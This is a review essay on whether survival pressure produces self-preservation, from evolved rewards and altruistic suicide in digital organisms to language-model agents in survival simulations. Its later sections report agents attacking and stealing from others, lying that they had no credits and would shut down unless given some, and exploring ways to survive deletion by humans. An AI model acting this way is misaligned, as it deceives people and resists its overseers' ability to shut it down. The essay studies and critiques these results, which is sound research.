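The Cyber Rodent robots faced a similar problem, because they could learn to recharge or mate only after finding batteries and partners. Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, gave the robots fixed rewards for avoiding collisions, recharging and mating. Evolution then searched for additional rewards for intermediate states to encourage useful exploration. An earlier paper on the project, *Finding Exploratory Rewards by Embodied Evolution and Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2007), treated foraging and mating as constraints that a robot had to satisfy on average while it pursued its evolved reward.

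Singh and colleagues point out that the learning method was meant to keep the evolved reward from changing the policy a robot would eventually reach. Evolution could speed up a robot's learning to recharge, but the designers had already made recharging a goal. In the survival experiments by Elfwing and colleagues, evolution also adjusted the reward functions that agents used to learn basic survival behaviours. A reward function that led agents to collect batteries could spread only if it also left them time to mate.

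A poor balance between these values can harm a lineage. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) combined evolution with learning in simulated agents and found that agents rewarded for energy got better at obtaining it but lost interest in mating, so they left fewer descendants. Adding a separate reward for mating solved the problem. If rewards were inherited, selection would probably favour a similar correction, since a lineage that sought only energy would soon die out.

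### From hunger to a wish to continue existing

These experiments suggest that selection will often give learning agents local proxies such as hunger, thirst, aversion to predators or attraction to a charger's light. Another reason to expect this is that an agent can't learn from its own death, so anything that teaches it to avoid dying has to act earlier. Hunger acts while there is still time to eat, and pain acts while the damage is still limited. A learning algorithm can use deaths directly only if something outlives the agent, like the shared networks in Neural MMO.

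Even these proxies depend on what an agent can sense. Batali and Grundy object that Ackley and Littman gave the evaluation network direct inputs for its agent's health and energy, which determined death and reproduction. The network still had to evolve to rate higher levels of each as better, but it did not have to evolve a way to identify which features of the world mattered.

An agent can have several proxies without a general wish to continue existing. It might avoid hunger, pain and carnivores and still be indifferent to a switch that would end it painlessly. To avoid the switch because it wanted to go on existing, the agent would have to represent a future without itself, learn that the switch led there, and rate that future as worse than the alternative.

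None of the experiments in this section tested for such a concept, and two of them could not have. In Singh and colleagues' worlds, nothing the agent did could shorten its life. In the rebuilt Ackley and Littman world, the evaluation network is a single layer that adds up weighted inputs about nearby objects and the agent's condition. It can assign a low value to carnivores or low health, but it has no input for an unfamiliar threat and cannot predict what one would do.

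Selection might favour a more general value if threats differed so much between lives that no fixed list of proxies covered them. Their result, death, would still be the same, just as food stays valuable when its location changes. An agent would also need a way to recognise death without dying, perhaps by watching others die or by predicting the effects of events it had never experienced.

Changing the proxies may be easier. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) describes a simulated population whose reward functions changed while its members kept learning. The population gave up a harmful behaviour that its rewards had at first encouraged, and it responded appropriately to new objects. Its members did not need a concept of their own death to do this, because their rewards could change to suit each new danger or opportunity.

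## Self-sacrifice and programmed death in digital organisms

An inherited aversion to carnivores can spread because agents that die early usually leave fewer descendants. But an organism's genes can also spread through relatives that share many of them, so selection can favour its death if that helps the relatives enough.

### Hamilton's rule

W. D. Hamilton worked out when this happens. As Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, state the rule, a behaviour becomes more common when rb − c > 0, or equivalently

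rb > c

Here c is the fitness that the altruist loses, b is the fitness that the beneficiaries gain, and r is the relatedness between them. Relatedness measures how much more likely a beneficiary is to share the altruist's gene than a random member of the population. If a share p of the population carries the gene, and a share x of those that benefit from a carrier's act, then

r = (x − p)/(1 − p)

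so r is 1 for clones and 0 for neighbours drawn at random.

Suppose a gene makes an organism kill itself in a way that helps its neighbours. The organism would otherwise have had two more offspring, so c = 2. Its death lets its neighbours have four more offspring between them, so b = 4. One organism in five carries the gene, so p = 0.2.

| Share of the helped neighbours that carry the gene, x | r | rb | c | Effect of selection |
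|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.75 | 3 | 2 | Favours the death |
| 40% | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | Opposes it |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 2 | Opposes it |

The population loses two carriers of the gene in both rows, but it gains 3.2 in the first and only 1.6 in the second. The rule is slightly stricter than this count, because the gene's share of the population has to rise, not just the number of carriers. The organism doesn't have to recognise its relatives or know that its death will help them.

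### Organisms that explode

Some strains of the bacterium *E. coli* behave this way. A cell makes a toxin until it bursts, and the toxin kills nearby bacteria that lack resistance. The cell's relatives are usually resistant, so they survive and face less competition. In a well-stirred liquid, these strains gain an advantage only once they make up more than about 2 per cent of the population. In soft agar, where relatives stay together, they can gain an advantage even when they start as one cell in a million.

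*More Bang For Your Buck* (Johnson, Strauss and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2004 experiment in which Goings and colleagues gave the self-copying programs in Avida a similar way to kill themselves. Suicide evolved even though the organisms could not communicate. It was most likely to evolve where an organism probably had relatives nearby, and less likely where relatives were scattered at random.

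Johnson and colleagues then added a way for organisms to sense their relatives. The first organism in each run could only copy itself, but mutation could introduce two new instructions, which evolution had to connect. One measures the proportion of surrounding cells that contain relatives, defined as organisms whose programs differ by at most three instructions. The other makes the organism explode with a probability of 5 per cent if a stored value permits it, and the explosion kills every non-relative in the surrounding block of 5 by 5 cells.

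After 30,000 updates, or about 3,000 generations, the median number of times an organism executed the explosion instruction was 2.00, compared with 0.04 for a control instruction that had no effect. Two executions give at most about a 10 per cent chance of exploding. Organisms that could sense their relatives killed more competitors per explosion than those that could not, and they won when the two types competed.

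### The rise and fall of cheaters

The subtitle of the 2004 paper, "The rise and fall of kin-cheaters", refers to relatives that receive help without giving as much. Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010), in *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, explain why such cheaters can spread and then disappear. A mutant that gives less still receives help from its closest relatives, so it out-reproduces them. Once its descendants have replaced those relatives, they can get help only from other cheaters. More distant relatives, which still help one another but no longer treat the cheaters as kin, then replace the cheaters.

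In Clune and colleagues' experiments, altruism meant donating energy rather than dying. With each donation, the donor lost 5 units of energy and the recipient gained 50, and each organism could donate up to 100 times. Each experiment had 50 trials in a world of 3,600 cells. When organisms could donate to a parent or offspring, they evolved to do so almost as often as the limit allowed. They were far less likely to execute an instruction that donated to a random neighbour. When they could donate only to random neighbours, they executed that instruction less often than a neutral one. So although offspring settled next to their parents, a benefit ten times the donor's loss was not enough for altruism to evolve without some way of directing help to relatives.

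The researchers then offered increasingly accurate ways to choose a recipient.

| New option | Option that organisms used most |
|---|---|
| Parents and offspring | Parents and offspring |
| Neighbours with more than about 85% of the same program | Similar neighbours |
| Neighbours that have used this same option at least once | Similar neighbours |
| Neighbours that have used this same option at least 100 times | The new option |
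| Neighbours that have used this same option exactly as often as the donor | The new option |

The third and fourth options are versions of a "green beard" gene, which produces a visible sign of itself and directs help to others with the sign. The third failed because one donation was enough to qualify for help, so organisms that donated only once did better than those that donated more. When Clune and colleagues raised the required number to 25, 50 or 100, donations rose to roughly that number and no further.

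With the last option, recipients differed from donors by about 53 edits on average, in programs of only 100 instructions. Overall genetic similarity was almost unrelated to who received help. Selection favoured help to organisms that carried the same gene for helping, at the same level of generosity.

### Whether helping relatives is enough

Living single-celled organisms also have genetic programs for killing themselves, but biologists disagree about how these programs arose. They might be side effects of earlier adaptations, by-products of useful genes, or malfunctions. In *Programmed cell death can increase the efficacy of microbial bet hedging*, Libby, Driscoll and Ratcliff (2018) describe another group of hypotheses, in which self-destruction benefits the remaining cells by removing damaged or infected ones.

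Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria (2019), in *Suicidal selection*, used Avida to test whether help to relatives could produce suicide on its own. They switched off the rewards for computing logical functions and kept every program at 100 instructions. Organisms died only when a neighbour's offspring overwrote them or when they killed themselves. Mutation could introduce a suicide instruction, which worked on 5 per cent of attempts. In one version, a suicide made the future offspring of relatives within two cells run five times as fast. In another, it slowed the future offspring of non-relatives to a fifth of normal speed. In the control, it had no effect on other organisms.

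The researchers also varied how many differences two programs could have and still count as relatives. At a limit of 100, all organisms counted as relatives. They ran each version 30 times for about 2,000 generations.

| Differences allowed between relatives | Attempted suicide when relatives gained | Attempted suicide when non-relatives lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.58% | 7.33% |
| 3 | 12.52% | 7.11% |
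| 100 | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| 3, but death had no effect on others (control) | 0.09% | 0.09% |

The paper also gives a figure of 10.32 per cent for the 12.52 per cent result. When every organism counted as a relative, a harmful suicide was useless because it had no possible victims. A helpful suicide benefited every organism nearby, including those without the suicide instruction. Early in these runs, each helpful suicide benefited about 18 organisms without the instruction, compared with about 5 when the limit for relatives was three differences. Those organisms could then use their extra speed to displace carriers of the instruction.

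When death helped relatives, a limit of zero excluded cheaters, but it also excluded mutants that still carried the suicide instruction. As a result, when suicide first appeared, each death helped only about 7 neighbours instead of 20.

Actual suicides remained uncommon. If 12.52 per cent of organisms each tried once, about 6 in 1,000 would die that way. The fivefold effect was deliberately extreme, and organisms identified relatives without error. The experiment therefore shows that benefits to relatives can be enough for suicide to evolve, but it doesn't show how often this happened in living cells.

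### A test of the threshold

The values of r, b and c are difficult to calculate for Avida's suicides because the effects of each suicide depend on which organisms are nearby. Waibel and colleagues set all three values directly in a simulation where eight small wheeled robots pushed food items to a white wall. A neural network controlled each robot's wheels, and one of its outputs determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item, worth c, or gave it up so that the other seven could share a larger reward, worth b.

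The researchers controlled relatedness by cloning. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, for example, each clone is identical to six of the other seven robots and the outsider is identical to none, so the average relatedness is 0.75. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and evolved 20 populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations under each combination.

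In every case, robots evolved to share most of their food when r was greater than c/b and little of it when r was smaller. When the robots in a group were unrelated, sharing fell almost to zero even if the cost was a hundredth of the benefit. When r equalled c/b, average sharing stayed close to its starting level of one half and individual populations varied widely, as expected by chance if selection were neutral.

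Hamilton's original rule assumes that each mutation has a small effect, but in one set of tests about 40 per cent of mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter. The rule's predictions still held. Waibel and colleagues kept another of its assumptions, that the value of a shared item does not depend on how much others share. In nature, the benefits of cooperation often depend on how many others cooperate. The robots also gave up points instead of their lives, although under the rule these sacrifices differ only in the size of c, the fitness the altruist loses.

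### Cells that did the damaging work

An organism can also end its own line of descent without dying. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis*, Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) simulated 400 groups of up to 25 self-copying cells, each group grown from a single founder. Cells earned resources by computing logical functions. Once a group had collected 500 units, one of its eligible cells, chosen at random, founded a new group that replaced an existing one.

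Computing any function except the simplest could damage the cell's program. At the damage level that Goldsby and colleagues studied most closely, each instruction had a 0.075 per cent chance of mutating every time the cell performed such a function. A cell could also execute an instruction that permanently barred it and its offspring from founding new groups.

At that level of damage, about 72 per cent of cells evolved to bar themselves from founding groups, and these cells did 99 per cent of the damaging work. They performed an average of 64 damaging functions each, compared with 0.59 for the cells that could still found groups. In a program of 100 instructions, that would mean about five mutations for a barred cell and 0.04 for an eligible one. The barred cells resemble an animal's body cells, and the eligible cells resemble its eggs and sperm.

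Few cells gave up reproduction when the work was harmless, since there was no damage to keep out of the next generation. Giving up reproduction was also rare when the work was ten or more times as damaging, because groups that began doing it soon ruined their programs. At the intermediate level, some cells first took on more of the work while still eligible to found new groups, and lineages barred them from doing so only later. To test whether that first step mattered, the researchers moved the damage from each task to whichever eligible cell had the least damage. This stopped cells from specialising in being damaged, and only 6 per cent gave up reproduction.

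The researchers also removed the barring instruction from some cells in populations that had already evolved to use it. These defectors became more common at first, because the simulator could now choose them as founders. But the groups they founded inherited more damage, and the defectors eventually died out.

Worker cells, which gave up reproduction, allowed groups to do work that would otherwise have been too dangerous. In a world where some functions did much more damage than others, 24 of the 27 runs that evolved worker cells also evolved the most damaging function, compared with only 3 of 30 runs in which cells could not bar themselves from reproducing. But the groups with workers aged faster. Late in life they collected resources at 18 per cent of their youthful rate, compared with 40 per cent for groups that could not evolve workers.

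### How built-in death can benefit a lineage

In these experiments, sacrifice gave the altruist's relatives an immediate advantage. Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2015), in *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection*, argue that selection can favour death even when the advantage appears only many generations later. In their model, each site on a grid is bare, contains food, or contains a consumer together with food. At each step:

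1. Food spreads from a site to each neighbouring bare site with probability g.
2. A consumer reproduces into each neighbouring site that contains only food, with probability p.
3. A consumer uses up its food with probability v, dies, and leaves bare ground.
4. A consumer dies of built-in causes with probability q and leaves its food behind.

Offspring inherit p and q from their parent, with occasional mutations. The researchers call a consumer immortal if q is fixed at zero for it and its descendants, although it can still starve. In the main version, reproducing takes nothing from the parent, so dying sooner never gives a consumer more offspring.

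Built-in death evolved for every combination of g and v that the researchers tried. With g = 0.13 and v = 0.2, the average built-in lifespan settled at 2.7 steps, or a q of about 0.37. At that lifespan, roughly 65 per cent of deaths left food for neighbours to reproduce into, compared with none among immortals. When consumers used up food very slowly, the average built-in lifespan was 170 steps.

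Mutants that lived longer than the rest of the population left more descendants at first, sometimes for hundreds of generations. But offspring settle next to their parents, so the mutants' descendants lived on ground their ancestors had stripped of food. Types that died sooner left food near their own descendants and eventually replaced the longer-lived ones. A mutant's early growth rate, λ, would therefore predict the wrong winner.

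Werfel and colleagues also introduced single consumers into established populations and recorded how often their descendants took over completely. In at least 100,000 trials per setting, consumers whose descendants could evolve built-in death replaced immortal populations 1.2 to 2.5 per cent of the time. Immortal newcomers did so only 0.002 to 0.028 per cent of the time. In several million trials, immortals never replaced a population with built-in death.

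Adding random deaths from outside causes lowered the built-in death rate that evolved, because the outside deaths already spared some of the food. This is another case where a more dangerous world can select for bodies that last longer.

### Objections about groups and about the model

Critics of programmed ageing object that a mutant without the program would benefit from others' deaths while avoiding its own, so the program should disappear. Nahum, Harding and Kerr (2011) describe a general version of this problem in their chapter of *In the Light of Evolution*. Individuals that use shared resources sparingly lose out to greedy neighbours, even when greed harms the whole group. Werfel and colleagues accept that selfish mutants gain at first, but reply that the gain is temporary when their descendants have to live in the surroundings the mutants have depleted.

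Williams, whose theory of ageing appeared earlier, thought biologists should explain traits by selection among groups only when selection within groups could not explain them. Selection among groups can change a trait when people impose it. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (2014) describes an experiment in which Wade selected groups of flour beetles by the number of beetles in each. After nine rounds, groups selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20. But Wade chose which groups would continue, so the experiment doesn't show that such selection happens in nature. The simulation by Werfel and colleagues is more relevant here because it has no predefined groups and no rule that rewards them.

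Werfel and colleagues also claim that kin selection alone can't explain their result, because it covers only help within a generation or to immediate descendants. They argue that extending it to distant descendants would make it just another name for evolution. Many biologists would reject the narrower definition, since distant descendants are still relatives. In a related dispute, Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, defend Hamilton's framework against recent claims that it can't explain extreme altruism in social insects, and attribute the supposed problems to misunderstandings. Goldsby and colleagues describe the same outcome, the fate of their defectors, both as selection between groups and as selection for helping relatives.

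A more serious limitation is that the result depends on the model's assumptions. Built-in death did not evolve when offspring travelled so far that the population was effectively well mixed, or when food was so abundant that consumers could eat and reproduce at the maximum rate. Werfel and colleagues reply that real organisms usually have limited food and dispersal. They also obtained the result in versions of the model with fixed lifespans, moving consumers, gradual depletion of food, sexual reproduction, and consumers that could slow down when food was scarce. These variations make it unlikely that one arbitrary rule produced the result, but they don't show that self-limited lifespans are common in nature. The researchers present direct selection for death as an addition to the standard explanations of ageing.

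### Self-preservation of a lineage

These experiments contradict the claim that survival pressure always produces self-preserving individuals. As before, survival acted only as a filter on Avida's organisms, but some evolved instructions that could kill them. Whether these instructions spread depended on who used the space, food or speed freed by a death. In a world where every agent has the same body and senses, changing where offspring settle could therefore be enough to make self-sacrifice evolve or disappear.

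But a lineage can persist because its members' inherited code makes them die. The exploding organisms killed unrelated competitors, and did so more effectively when they could sense their relatives. In Werfel and colleagues' model, populations without built-in death died out under several settings even on grids of 2,000 by 2,000 sites, while populations with it survived on much smaller grids.

*Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* (2022) measures this effect for colonies of altruists. Altruistic colonies reproduced more often and died less often than others. In one representative run, differences in colony death favoured altruism in 72.6 per cent of the time intervals and opposed it in 1.0 per cent. Differences in colony reproduction favoured it in 62.3 per cent and opposed it in 8.5 per cent.

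Self-sacrifice can preserve a lineage even if no member represents the lineage or has its survival as a goal. Tests of individuals can therefore miss self-preservation at a higher level. If a researcher offered an exploding organism a way to avoid its own death, the organism might not use it. The researcher might still find it very hard to replace the population with another type, because each attempt would place unrelated organisms within range of the next explosion.

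## Language-model agents placed in survival simulations

Avida's organisms evolved self-sacrifice over thousands of generations. A language model, by contrast, enters a survival simulation already trained, and nothing that happens there changes its weights. Its developers first trained it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of mostly human writing, then usually trained it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

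A program turns a language model into an agent by sending it a prompt that describes the agent's situation and the actions it can take. The model replies with an action, which the program carries out. The reply can also include notes for the program to add to later prompts, so the agent can react to past events even though its network doesn't change.

If an agent starves in these simulations, the same model still controls the other agents and any offspring. Because all lineages share the same weights, survival doesn't select for better ones, and it isn't used as a reward to train the model. The simulations measure how a model behaves, given its earlier training, when a prompt describes a world in which it can die.

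### A Sugarscape without instructions to survive

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a world based on Sugarscape. The grid has 30 by 30 cells, and an agent gains 50 units of energy by moving onto a food source. Each prompt gives the agent's energy, the relative positions of nearby food and agents, and the agent's notes from the last three steps. The agent has to write down its thoughts and feelings before it chooses an action.

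The prompt sets no survival objective, but it states that an agent dies if its energy drops below zero and that it can attack and kill nearby agents to get their energy.

Lone agents collected two to three times as much energy when the prompt listed the coordinates of food as when it showed the same positions on a map made of text characters.

Masumori and Ikegami also let GPT-4o-mini agents reproduce in a world with plenty of food. The population grew exponentially for 200 steps, which they interpret as a sign of an intrinsic drive to reproduce. However, the agents had only six actions to choose from, so an agent choosing at random would reproduce about one time in six whenever it had enough energy. They compared the agents' movements with a random walk, but they report no such comparison for reproduction.

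When agents could also share and attack, and the population was capped at 60, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents shared little and tried to reproduce often. Once the GPT-4.1-mini agents had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, they mostly stayed where they were.

### Killing a neighbour or crossing poison

Two further tests put agents in immediate danger. In the scarcity test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, and the other agent's energy could add at most 20 more. In a variant, each agent was also told in its prompt that it was a player in a simulation game.

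In the poison test, the prompt instructed an agent to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps, but warned that the agent had to cross a poisoned area to get there and would die soon after stepping on it. A control version offered a safe path. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each behaviour occurred.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked in the "game" | Shared energy (no game) | Followed the task into poison | Followed the task on a safe path |
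|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 33.3 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 100 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the percentages describe only those versions.

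### Whether the results show a survival instinct

Masumori and Ikegami describe the scarcity results as the first empirical evidence of genuine survival instincts in language-model agents. The claim appears to rest on only six trials per model, since every percentage in the table is a multiple of one sixth and the averages and standard deviations reported for sharing also fit six trials exactly. GPT-4o therefore probably attacked in five of six trials without the game sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 8 per cent of the time. A zero in the table doesn't show that a model never attacks, because a model that attacks in 30 per cent of trials would still go six trials without attacking about 12 per cent of the time.

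The prompt also made attacking an obvious choice. When no food was in view, it was the only listed action that would immediately raise an agent's energy. Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with milder wording and saw similar behaviour, so the word "kill" probably did not cause the attacks, but the prompt still listed attacking as an option. One agent sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The agent gave survival as its reason, but a model can write a plausible reason that had no influence on its choice.

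Masumori and Ikegami interpret the game sentence's effect on GPT-4o as a sign that the model's aggression reflected a survival instinct rather than game-playing. If the effect is real, it also means one sentence can remove most of the aggression. A disposition that depends so much on how the prompt describes the situation is unlikely to be a stable goal.

An agent's refusal to enter the poison is also ambiguous. Models that followed the task in every trial advanced 6.7 cells on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path, so the poison probably killed them before they reached the treasure. An agent that expected this had no reason to go in even if it cared only about the task, because it had to survive to finish. A clearer test would guarantee that the agent could collect the treasure before it died.

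GPT-4o-mini's results add little evidence either way. It followed the task in half of the safe trials and a third of the poisoned ones, a difference of one trial in six. Even on the safe path, it averaged 9.3 moves that Masumori and Ikegami classed as hesitation, so it may simply have navigated badly.

The paper's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive doesn't fit its own results. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which the paper classes as larger models, never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also always entered the poison when the task required it.

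GPT-4.1 is the hardest model to reconcile with a universal survival instinct. In the scarcity test it neither attacked nor shared, and in the poison test it entered the poison zone every time. Masumori and Ikegami still conclude that all the models made survival-oriented decisions, because they count reproduction and helping the group as well as self-preservation. Hardly any sensible behaviour could count against a claim defined this broadly.

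### Survival behaviour learned from human text

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned survival-oriented reasoning from human writing. People write about how they find food, avoid danger and compete for scarce goods, and a model that learns to predict this writing also learns what people tend to do when they are starving. If a prompt then describes an agent that is running out of energy, the model is likely to continue with a search for food or a fight over someone else's. If this is right, natural selection contributed to the behavior by acting on the ancestors of the people who wrote the text, not on the model.

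This explanation is plausible, but Masumori and Ikegami did not test it. All eight models presumably learned from similar collections of human writing, yet their attack rates ranged from 0 to 83 per cent. Something else must explain the differences, and the models' later training is an obvious candidate. Human writing also contains many stories about people who share their last food or die for a cause. It could account for Claude 3.5 Haiku's sharing and GPT-4.1's walk into the poison as well as for GPT-4o's attacks, so the explanation does not predict which of these a model will do.

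A researcher could test whether a model's behaviour comes from stories about starvation by rewording the prompt without changing the simulation's rules. The researcher could call energy a "balance" and state that the program will stop requesting actions from an agent whose balance is empty, without mentioning death or killing. If the behaviour comes from those stories, it should change once the prompt no longer resembles them. A model that prefers to keep operating should still protect its balance, provided it understands the rule.

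### Donations and sabotage in the Energy Society

In *The Energy Society*, Lucas Hansen and colleagues used a prompt that puts survival first. Each agent's other goal was to maximise its own energy in the competitive version and the group's total energy in the cooperative version.

Agents pay for every token, a word or part of a word, that they generate. Each call to a model costs

C = k × T × S^α

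where T is the number of tokens, S is the model's size in billions of parameters, k is 0.015 and α is normally 0.5. A reply of 1,000 tokens therefore costs 30 units for a model of size 4 and 45 for one of size 9. The jobs are exam questions, and a correct answer earns 200, 500 or 800 units depending on its difficulty. An agent that deliberates for too long can spend more than it earns. In the competitive version, the largest model spent an average of 451 units per round.

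Five small models took part together for 30 rounds, and the researchers ran each version five times.

| Model | Rounds active, competitive | Rounds active, cooperative | Share of actions spent donating, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

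No agent donated in the competitive version. In the cooperative version, almost all donations went to the two largest models, which kept running out of energy. Gemma4-E4B ran out in two of the five cooperative runs and Qwen3.5-4B in one, but neither ran out in the competitive version. Hansen and colleagues attribute this partly to the donations Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B made.

Even agents whose stated primary motivation was survival gave energy away at the risk of running out themselves. This resembles self-sacrifice in Avida, but the cause is different. These agents had no descendants or relatives to benefit, and changing the goal in the prompt was enough to make the donations appear or disappear. Running out of energy was also less serious than death because it was reversible.

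The donations were a poor way to increase the group's energy because, in the cooperative version, the two largest models earned only 0.45 and 0.36 units from jobs for each unit they spent, so most of the energy they received was lost. When the researchers removed the extra energy use for size by setting α to 0, no agent ran out of energy and none donated, even in the cooperative version. This suggests that agents donated to revive others rather than to even out their holdings.

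Hansen and colleagues also let agents spend 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone. Agents did this only four times, and all four were Qwen3-8B in the competitive version. Sabotage may have been rare because it used up an agent's turn and earned it nothing, rather than because the agents were restrained. In Masumori and Ikegami's world, by contrast, an agent that killed a neighbour gained its energy. Agents in the competitive version did more often recommend the same job to several others, who would have to split the reward if they all succeeded, and they sometimes asked rivals for donations.

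Scarcity had less effect than Hansen and colleagues expected. When they halved the number of jobs, the three smaller models still survived every competitive run. But the researchers ran each setting only five times, so they warn against reading much into small differences. They also cite earlier studies with conflicting results. Ma and colleagues found that competitive survival pressure made agents in a debate compete excessively and perform worse, while Dai and colleagues found that survival incentives and scarce resources could make a simulated society more cooperative.

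### Fifteen days in Emergence World

Agents in the Energy Society could choose from only a few actions. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town with more than 40 places and 120 tools, where agents can talk, publish, vote, steal and burn down buildings. The researchers work for Emergence AI, the company that built the simulation. They ran five towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture of the four.

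An agent's energy falls constantly, and recharging costs credits. Agents start with three credits and can earn more by persuading the others to vote for their achievements. They can also receive credits as gifts or steal them. Proposals need 70 per cent approval and can add or remove agents, although no town gained a new agent.

*EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account from May 2026, reports the number of recorded crimes, defined as successful punches, thefts and acts of arson.

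| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Recorded crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 |

These figures come from one run of each town, though the researchers ran each several times and report that the overall pattern was consistent. The figures are also uncertain because Akkil and colleagues count 237 crimes in the mixed town, while the company counts 352. They used cheaper versions of the models rather than the companies' best ones, and they caution against ranking the models on these results.

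Every agent in the Gemini town survived, and the town had hundreds of crimes, while every agent in the GPT-5-mini town died with almost no crime. But only theft brings in credits, and thefts made up just 24 of the 237 crimes that Akkil and colleagues counted in the mixed town, so most of the crime did nothing directly to keep the criminal alive.

The prompt gave agents other reasons for violence. Each agent needed influence as well as energy, and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to gain it, then warned that physical violence was criminal. The agent acting as conflict mediator was told to "manufacture productive conflict", using physical confrontation if necessary. Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas. All the models received the same instructions, so comparisons between them are still informative, but the total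 amount of crime is weak evidence of what agents would do without such encouragement.

The prompt also included a warning, in capital letters, that agents would die if their energy reached zero, and it made living part of their ultimate goal. The GPT-5-mini agents received this warning but did not take the actions they needed to stay alive, so an instruction to survive was not enough to produce competent self-preserving behaviour.

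### Lies, retaliation and a vote for removal

The Claude town, which had no crimes, had the most verified lies. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims against the record of credits and found 18 messages there in which an agent said it had no credits left while it still held some. The agent typically added that it would shut down unless someone sent it a credit. The researchers confirmed seven such messages in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town.

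These agents used the threat of their own death to get resources, which is closer to self-preserving behaviour than most of the recorded crimes. However, a lie that one agent repeated to five others was counted five times, and the suspect messages from the Claude town came from only about six episodes. The Grok town lasted four days, so its agents had less time to lie.

An agent's companions seemed to affect its behaviour. Crimes made up 4.6 per cent of Grok agents' actions in their own town and 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Fights began in the Grok town within hours, when one agent punched another and the victim hit back. By contrast, Kade, a Claude agent that had committed no crimes in the Claude town, threatened a Gemini agent, Flora, in the mixed town and stole from it twice. Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice. The models' weights were the same in both towns, so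 the text describing other agents' actions probably contributed to these changes. However, the mixed town had only two or three agents of each kind, and the figures come from one run.

An agent called Mira went against its instruction to live by casting the deciding vote for its own removal after relations in its town broke down, according to Emergence AI. In its diary, Mira described the vote as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* appears to place this in the mixed town, where Mira and another agent, Flora, both ran on Gemini and had labelled each other romantic partners. The two committed 216 of the 237 crimes that Akkil and colleagues counted there.

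Mira's vote shows that language-model agents don't always try to continue existing, even when their prompt tells them to. It doesn't show that the model preferred to stop. Doomed characters in fiction often choose to die, and after two weeks of conflict, arson and romance, the agent's notes may have read much like such a story. The human-text explanation can therefore account for this case as easily as for the attacks by GPT-4o, which again shows how little it rules out.

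### A sequel with unexpected threats

Emergence AI released a second version in September 2026, and Barkley (2026) reported the company's results for Bloomberg in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*. The researchers ran seven identical worlds for 16 days with different models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and exposed the agents to unexpected events such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. In one scenario, agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent.

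When agents believed that humans might shut the experiment down, they explored ways of surviving deletion. This is closer to the test of an unfamiliar threat than anything in the first version, where agents knew from the start what would kill them. But Barkley does not say which models did this, how often it happened or how far they got. The article also leaves out what the prompts said about survival. If they again told agents that their ultimate goal was to live, the agents were pursuing a goal that the researchers had given them. (The next section considers whether training can make a model avoid shutdown without such an instruction.)

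## Does survival behaviour last after the pressure is removed?

Language-model agents enter a survival simulation with their dispositions already formed, so their behaviour there can't show whether survival pressure produces lasting dispositions. Testing that requires agents that survival pressure has shaped. An experimenter can test whether their behaviour is entrenched by ending the pressure (removal) or training against the behaviour (reversal), and whether it carries over by moving the agents to a different world or task (transfer).

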